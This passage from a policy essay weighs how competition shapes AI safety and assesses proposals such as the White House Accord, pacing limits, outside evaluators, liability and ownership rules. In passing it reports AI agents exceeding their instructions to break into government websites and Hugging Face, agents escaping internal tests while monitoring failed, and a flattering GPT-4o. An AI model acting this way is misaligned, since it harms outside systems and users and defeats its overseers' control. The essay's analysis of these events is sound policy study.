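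*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The week before, the company had also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

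This is good evidence that competition still leaves a developer a choice. OpenAI had a more capable model ready to sell, powerful rivals and a need for revenue, and it still held the model back. Its researchers raised concerns during internal testing and their managers acted on them, unlike with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The cost to OpenAI was probably moderate, however, because it could keep selling the previous model and customers were using GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November. Paying customers would also have noticed the faults OpenAI had found, so in this case they and the public wanted much the same thing.

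OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny that month. Bonta had announced his investigation in September, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after the cancellation. OpenAI's concern may have been sincere, but other companies could not be sure it would make the same decision under less scrutiny.

Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but worried that it had been left to the company. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily remove the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the cancelled model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that OpenAI had not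 published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

### What former employees can tell us

Some of the most direct accusations about AI companies' priorities come from former employees. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to a Fox Business report on Florida's lawsuit, he had earlier emailed the board that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and alignment and safety third. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet launch dates. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) notes that a succession of former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said these companies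 do not take safety seriously enough.

These people knew the companies well, and speaking out can cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing shares worth a fortune when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. But some of them had left before the events their remarks might be used to explain. Saunders left about three months before GPT-4o's launch, and Kokotajlo, who said of the companies that "they're all in a rush", left a year before the tests of o3. Their remarks are stronger evidence about the culture they worked in than about any particular test. Leike was still at OpenAI when it tested GPT-4o, though he led a different team, and he then joined Anthropic, a competitor.

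Reporters also hear from an unrepresentative group. An employee who thinks a week of testing was plenty has little reason to contact a reporter, and some who disagree may be afraid to. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed a letter asking AI companies to release their workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how common the problem is, and details that a company confirms, such as the single week for GPT-4o, are better evidence than general judgments of its culture.

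### How well each link is documented

The table separates what happened from the evidence that competition caused it.

| Case | What changed | Evidence that competition was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week of tests for catastrophic risks, as OpenAI confirmed | Alleged in Florida's lawsuit, and consistent with the dates |
| o3, April 2025 | Days of testing, according to people involved | Anonymous sources named rivals as the reason |
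| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, 2025 | Safety documents three and six weeks after release | Inferred |
| OpenAI's safety framework, April 2025 | Permission to lower safeguards | Documented: the clause refers to other developers |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 | No more commitment to pause alone | Documented: Anthropic gave competition as one reason |
| OpenAI's internal tests, July 2026 | Agents escaped and monitoring failed | Inferred from an alleged preference for growth |
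| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the release | None: OpenAI held back despite its rivals |

The documented links to competition all concern what companies allow themselves to do. A company may never have used a clause that permits weaker safeguards, and one that dropped a promise to pause might never have had to pause anyway. The best evidence that competition affected the tests themselves is the testimony behind the Financial Times report, which nobody outside the newspaper can examine.

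Two explanations fit these cases about equally well. Rivals may push a developer to launch sooner, or its leaders may want to launch as soon as they can even without rivals. No public case separates the two effects. The lawsuits could help, since both states can demand internal records during the litigation. Messages in which OpenAI's leaders discussed the GPT-4o launch date would be more useful evidence than many more interviews.

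## Proposals to change what firms are rewarded for

A limit that binds all AI developers at once should slow them down if they are hurrying because of their rivals. If their leaders would hurry anyway, the remedy has to change what those leaders gain from a fast launch or who decides when to launch. Measures of both kinds had been proposed by late 2026, though many were still promises or draft laws.

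### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The six were Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

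- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems,
- an internal team that checks that these controls work,
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again,
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord's text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". It acknowledges that Congress might eventually turn the measures into law. It doesn't set penalties, limit the speed of development, or require companies to publish the audit results.

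Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished job (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A signatory that skips its audit faces no penalty under the accord, but it could face legal trouble elsewhere. California already accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how strictly it controlled its tests, and a signed promise gives state lawyers another statement to compare with what a company did.

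Audits alone would not slow the race in Gan's model, because a lab would still gain as much from getting ahead, but they could reduce the danger. If audits made safety research twice as productive and labs kept to their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from the assumed 75% to 32%. In the model, labs speed up because speed has become less dangerous, so the probability falls only to 44%. Gan does not estimate whether real audits could reduce the risk by close to that much.

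### Amodei's plan for a slower race

Two weeks before he signed the accord, Amodei had proposed going much further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe the steps in his plan. Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their offices. With help from the US and other democratic governments, they would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".

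Governments would also negotiate with authoritarian states. Amodei thought the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A duty to test models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest.

In his second essay, in November, Amodei turned to legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five elements as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. None of this is federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in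 January, but the White House may resist any bill they pass.

Critics say the plan favors whoever is ahead, because a rule that slows every developer equally leaves them in the same order. According to Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have both argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could freeze their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning it. These objections are a good reason to have someone other than the leading labs set the limit, but a weaker reason to have no limit, because a rule that companies profit from can also protect the public.

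Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", is to build leading models carefully and so push other developers to copy its precautions. Mowshowitz objects that competing for the lead also pushes those developers to go faster, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

Others doubt that governments could cooperate. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Amodei answers that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That may be true for a country with a long lead, but one with a rival a few weeks behind would disagree.

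### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limit as a way to preserve that control, but also credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) says the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve.

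Such a limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested combining other measurements with pretraining loss, the average of −log p that the training software minimises. Researchers often express the loss as

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of about 7.4, so it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely ones. At a loss of 1.8, the perplexity is about 6.0. A developer might promise not to train a model to a loss below 1.8 until it could monitor its models' behaviour to an agreed standard.

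Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

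These drawbacks are connected. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so a developer at the limit could shift computing power to reinforcement learning and keep selling better models without changing its official loss figure. Savers in Goodhart's example responded similarly to a cap on one kind of deposit by moving their money into another.

Using several measures would make this harder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee a company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last is close to what Gan's common rule would limit. Only the company can supply that figure, unless outsiders can inspect its records.

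Pachocki's idea, as Kaplan summarises it, is for each developer to adopt the common limits individually. The first developer to reach a limit would then have to wait while its rivals caught up, and would have to trust them to stop there too. The limits would work better if a law imposed them or if every developer could verify the others' figures.

### Competition law

An agreement among rival AI companies to slow development may be illegal. US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and an agreement to hold back better models could be seen as doing that. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that competing on price would lead engineers to do dangerous work, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was unreasonable.

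Work on standards carries less antitrust risk. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which courts weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standards work against any harm to competition. But Gan also cites a law firm's warning that the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns.

Amodei wants the US government to give the leading developers antitrust waivers. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before addressing safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for a waiver "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, told Amodei that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules under the protection of a waiver. Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere would probably not be in the group.

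The critics have some historical support. In 1969, the US government accused the country's largest carmakers of using a joint research arrangement to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled the case. An exemption for AI developers would therefore have to cover agreements to slow down capabilities, but not agreements to slow down safety work or agreements on prices. A legal limit on the pace of capabilities development would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

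### Testing by outsiders

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers have to join FINRA and pay its costs, and it can fine them or bar them from the industry. A body with the same powers over AI could give developers a financial reason to pass safety tests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a body to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If membership were voluntary, a developer that expected to fail could decline to join.

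Musk suggested that developers test one another's models before release. Rivals would have a strong motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them and to learn each other's secrets.

Amodei proposes giving evaluators "employee-like access", with their own badges and laptops, so that they can check what a company does while it is still training and testing a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so an inspector who saw models only at launch would have come too late. Anthropic gave such access to six METR staff in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require embedded evaluators, and Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports it.

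METR's first months at Anthropic show how far a company can still control what the public learns. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR had the right to say where it had relied on hidden evidence, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

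Payment is the other difficulty. Olson reports that many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and accept free use of those companies' models, and that sceptics consider METR too close to Anthropic. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer if it depends on that developer for access.

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In a randomised trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned them to plants at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that had exceeded the limit, and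 the plants cut their pollution. AI evaluators could adopt the same payment rules, but the Gujarat auditors also had an agreed way to measure smoke and a regulator that could punish offenders.

AI evaluators mostly lack both. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone "can't change companies' behavior." She wants agreed measurements, a way to report failures to people outside the company, and a legal duty to fix them. Without that duty, a developer could release a model that had just failed its evaluation.

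### Liability for harm to others

Liability directly affects profit by making a firm pay for damage that would otherwise fall on strangers. How much it changes a firm's behaviour depends on how often victims win. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million and would prevent $10 million of fraud against people who are not its customers. Liability gives the developer a financial reason to add the safeguard only if it expects those victims to recover more than $2 million.

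| Share of the losses the developer has to pay | What the safeguard saves it | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | No |
| 10% | $1 million | No |
| 25% | $2.5 million | Yes |
| 100% | $10 million | Yes |

Many fraud victims would never learn that a chatbot wrote the message that fooled them, so the share who recover their losses in court could easily be below the 20% needed for the safeguard to pay for itself. Courts can make up for this by awarding successful plaintiffs more than they lost.

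Amodei would keep existing liability law, under which AI companies pay for harm only when they fail to take reasonable care. If a company takes reasonable care and still causes harm, the victims bear the loss, and the company has no reason to consider that loss when deciding how widely to sell its product. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it took reasonable care. This is harsher on careful firms, but courts don't have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months.

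Europe is moving further in this direction than the United States. From December 9, 2026, new EU rules on product liability treat software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injuries from a defective product, including medically recognised psychological harm, without proving that its maker was careless. The coverage of psychological harm could matter for companion apps. The rules do not cover purely financial losses, so a fraud victim would need another basis for a claim. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In the US, the cases against OpenAI in California and Florida have not yet established how far existing law applies.

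Liability is weakest against the largest harms. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $20 trillion of damage, bankruptcy limits what it pays to about 5% of the total. Compulsory insurance would normally cover the shortfall, but Anthropic has warned that insurers may lack the capacity. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability has to work alongside regulation.

### Laws that require testing and disclosure

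A testing law removes the commercial penalty for testing longer than one's rivals, because every developer has to do the same tests.

Such duties already apply in the EU. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate. California's SB 53 also requires incident reports, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

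The size of a fine matters less if outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken the law, as in the dispute over OpenAI's safety framework. The European duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the market, so experiments inside the company are harder to regulate. It is also too early to tell whether either law makes developers test more than they would have anyway.

The American laws may not last. In March 2026, the White House published a four-page framework that it wants to supersede state rules, according to Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026), which names Colorado, California, Utah and Texas as states with AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists it as proposed, not enacted. Supporters of a single national rule can fairly complain that fifty sets of requirements would burden small companies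 most, but a weak national rule that replaced state laws would remove the only binding duties that American developers now have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

### Disclosure to investors

Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly, whose AI Disclosures Project studies how AI companies operate, want companies to report the measures they actually use to run their products. A chatbot company might have to publish how many people use it each day and for how long, how many advertisements they see, and how the company tests changes. The proposal is modelled on financial accounting, where shareholders can judge a company's management because every listed firm has to count its revenue by published rules. If firms also had to report what they optimise for, outsiders could notice a shift towards advertising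 or engagement before it had done much harm.

Amazon's search results are an example of what such reports might reveal. Customers could not easily tell from a page of results how much of the best space Amazon had sold. A yearly figure for advertising's share of the top positions would have made the change in that share obvious.

Disclosure will change behaviour only if its readers object to what it reveals, and investors may approve. If a company publishes the average minutes its users spend each day, shareholders can compare the figure with its rivals', which gives managers a new reason to raise it. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies rarely warn investors about harms that fall mainly on society. Anthropic's warnings of catastrophe did not stop investors from buying a record amount of its stock. Strauss and O'Reilly's figures would probably be more useful to regulators, journalists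 and customers than to the shareholders for whom companies write their filings.

### Ownership

A company's owners choose the directors who appoint its managers, so changing the owners could change what the managers pursue. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints and can remove the business's directors, and one of its committees can stop a release on safety grounds. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' returns in decisions about safety and security.

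These formal powers are strong, but nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began. The foundation also held about a quarter of the business's shares, so its wealth rises with OpenAI's commercial success. This gives it more to spend on charity, but also a reason to hesitate before blocking a profitable product.

The nonprofit has used its greatest power, firing the chief executive, once. In November 2023, its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. They never said they were overruling a commercial decision, so the episode is not a clean test of whether the board can overrule one. It does show that employees and investors can make a board reverse a decision it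 had the legal right to make.

Since then, OpenAI has cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but published accounts credit its researchers and managers with the decision and do not report that the foundation ordered it. The structure also did not prevent the July attack. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is not publicly known whether those warnings reached the foundation's committee.

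Anthropic's trust has the narrower job of electing most of the directors. Its known acts are appointments, including Jay Kreps, the head of a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. There is no public case of the trust or its directors overruling Anthropic's management on a commercial matter. Perhaps the managers avoid proposing anything the trust would reject, or perhaps the trust rarely objects. Meeting minutes could show which explanation is right, since the appointments alone don't.

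Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its business, but says it doesn't always. A company owned by Anthropic's founders controls just over half the votes on general matters, so outside shareholders cannot easily force the founders to put profit first. This also makes Anthropic's restraint depend heavily on what the founders want.

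Public benefit status adds little protection for outsiders. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a company for failing to balance profit with its public purpose. People harmed by its products cannot sue on those grounds, so enforcement is left mostly to shareholders, who gain when the company neglects this duty.

### Post-growth proposals

O'Neill and colleagues propose changing the goals of the economy in which AI companies operate. For example, they suggest replacing maximising with "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for stopping at an option that is good enough. A developer would aim for adequate ratings or profits instead of the highest possible ones.

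In the earlier example of 10 units of effort, an equal split between pleasantness and accuracy gave a rating of 3.35 and left users only 5% below their greatest possible benefit, compared with 20% at the highest rating. A target of 3.35 would therefore be much safer than maximizing the rating if the developer met it with an equal split. But the developer could also meet it by spending 9.8 units on pleasantness and 0.2 on accuracy, which would leave users 43% below their best. A modest target keeps the developer from pushing the rating too high, but doesn't determine how the developer meets it. The developer still needs some measure of accuracy, or staff who care about it.

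A satisficing company also needs owners who accept a lower return. A foundation or a founder with voting control might, but shareholders who bought at a valuation based on expected rapid growth probably would not.

Resource caps are more concrete. Suppose AI uses 100 units of energy for 100 tasks, and a better chip then halves the energy per task. If demand triples because tasks have become cheaper, total use rises to 150 units. A cap of 100 units would allow at most 200 tasks, so greater efficiency could not raise total energy use. The EU already caps carbon emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and emissions from the covered sites have fallen by about half since 2005. The cap therefore partly covers European data centres that draw power from fossil fuels, but it does not limit their use of water or metals.

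A cap limits how much companies build, but they still choose what to build. Computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, and a bank that wants polished slides could still outbid a village that needs help with its crops.

O'Neill and colleagues also propose treating AI as a commons, a resource that a community shares and governs together. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries and irrigation systems that users had managed well for generations, usually with clear rules about who could take what and local people checking on one another. An AI model that anyone can copy has no such limits on who can use it. Gan's model does suggest one advantage of sharing. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But real labs publish late and withhold some findings, and publishing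 would also help foreign rivals and criminals.

Many economists reject the premise behind these measures. Benjamin Friedman argues that growing economies tend to become more tolerant and generous, because people who are getting richer resent others less. Branko Milanović objects that if world output stopped growing, raising the incomes of the poor would require very deep cuts in rich countries. The EU's economy grew while its capped emissions fell, which supporters of growth can cite as a sign that governments can limit a particular harm without giving up growth in general. This is a strong reply to the case for caps as a post-growth policy, but it is not an argument against caps themselves. No government has adopted the wider programme, so we lack evidence about its effect on AI.

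### Which premise each proposal attacks

The table matches each proposal to one of the four premises behind the argument that AI systems become what firms reward.

| Proposal | Premise it attacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Training produces what developers reward: audits could catch unwanted behaviour | No penalties, and no limit on speed |
| Amodei's speed limits | Competition forces others to follow | Needs governments, including China's, to agree |
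| OpenAI's capability limits | Competition forces others to follow | Developers can game the measure |
| Standards body with power to block sales | Firms reward what sells: unsafe models would stop selling | Does not exist yet |
| Evaluators inside companies | Training produces what developers reward: outsiders could find hidden faults | Companies control access and can redact evidence |
| Liability | Commercial success departs from the public interest | Victims often cannot trace the harm, and no firm could pay for a catastrophe |
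| Testing and disclosure laws | Competition forces others to follow: every developer bears the same duties | Developers write some of the rules themselves |
| Disclosure to investors | Firms reward what sells | Investors may welcome what they learn |
| Foundation or trust control | Firms reward what sells | No known case of overruling a commercial decision |
| Satisficing | Firms reward what sells | Adequate ratings can still hide poor accuracy |
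| Resource caps | Commercial success departs from the public interest | The highest bidders still choose the uses |
| AI as a commons | Competition forces others to follow | Sharing also helps criminals and foreign rivals |
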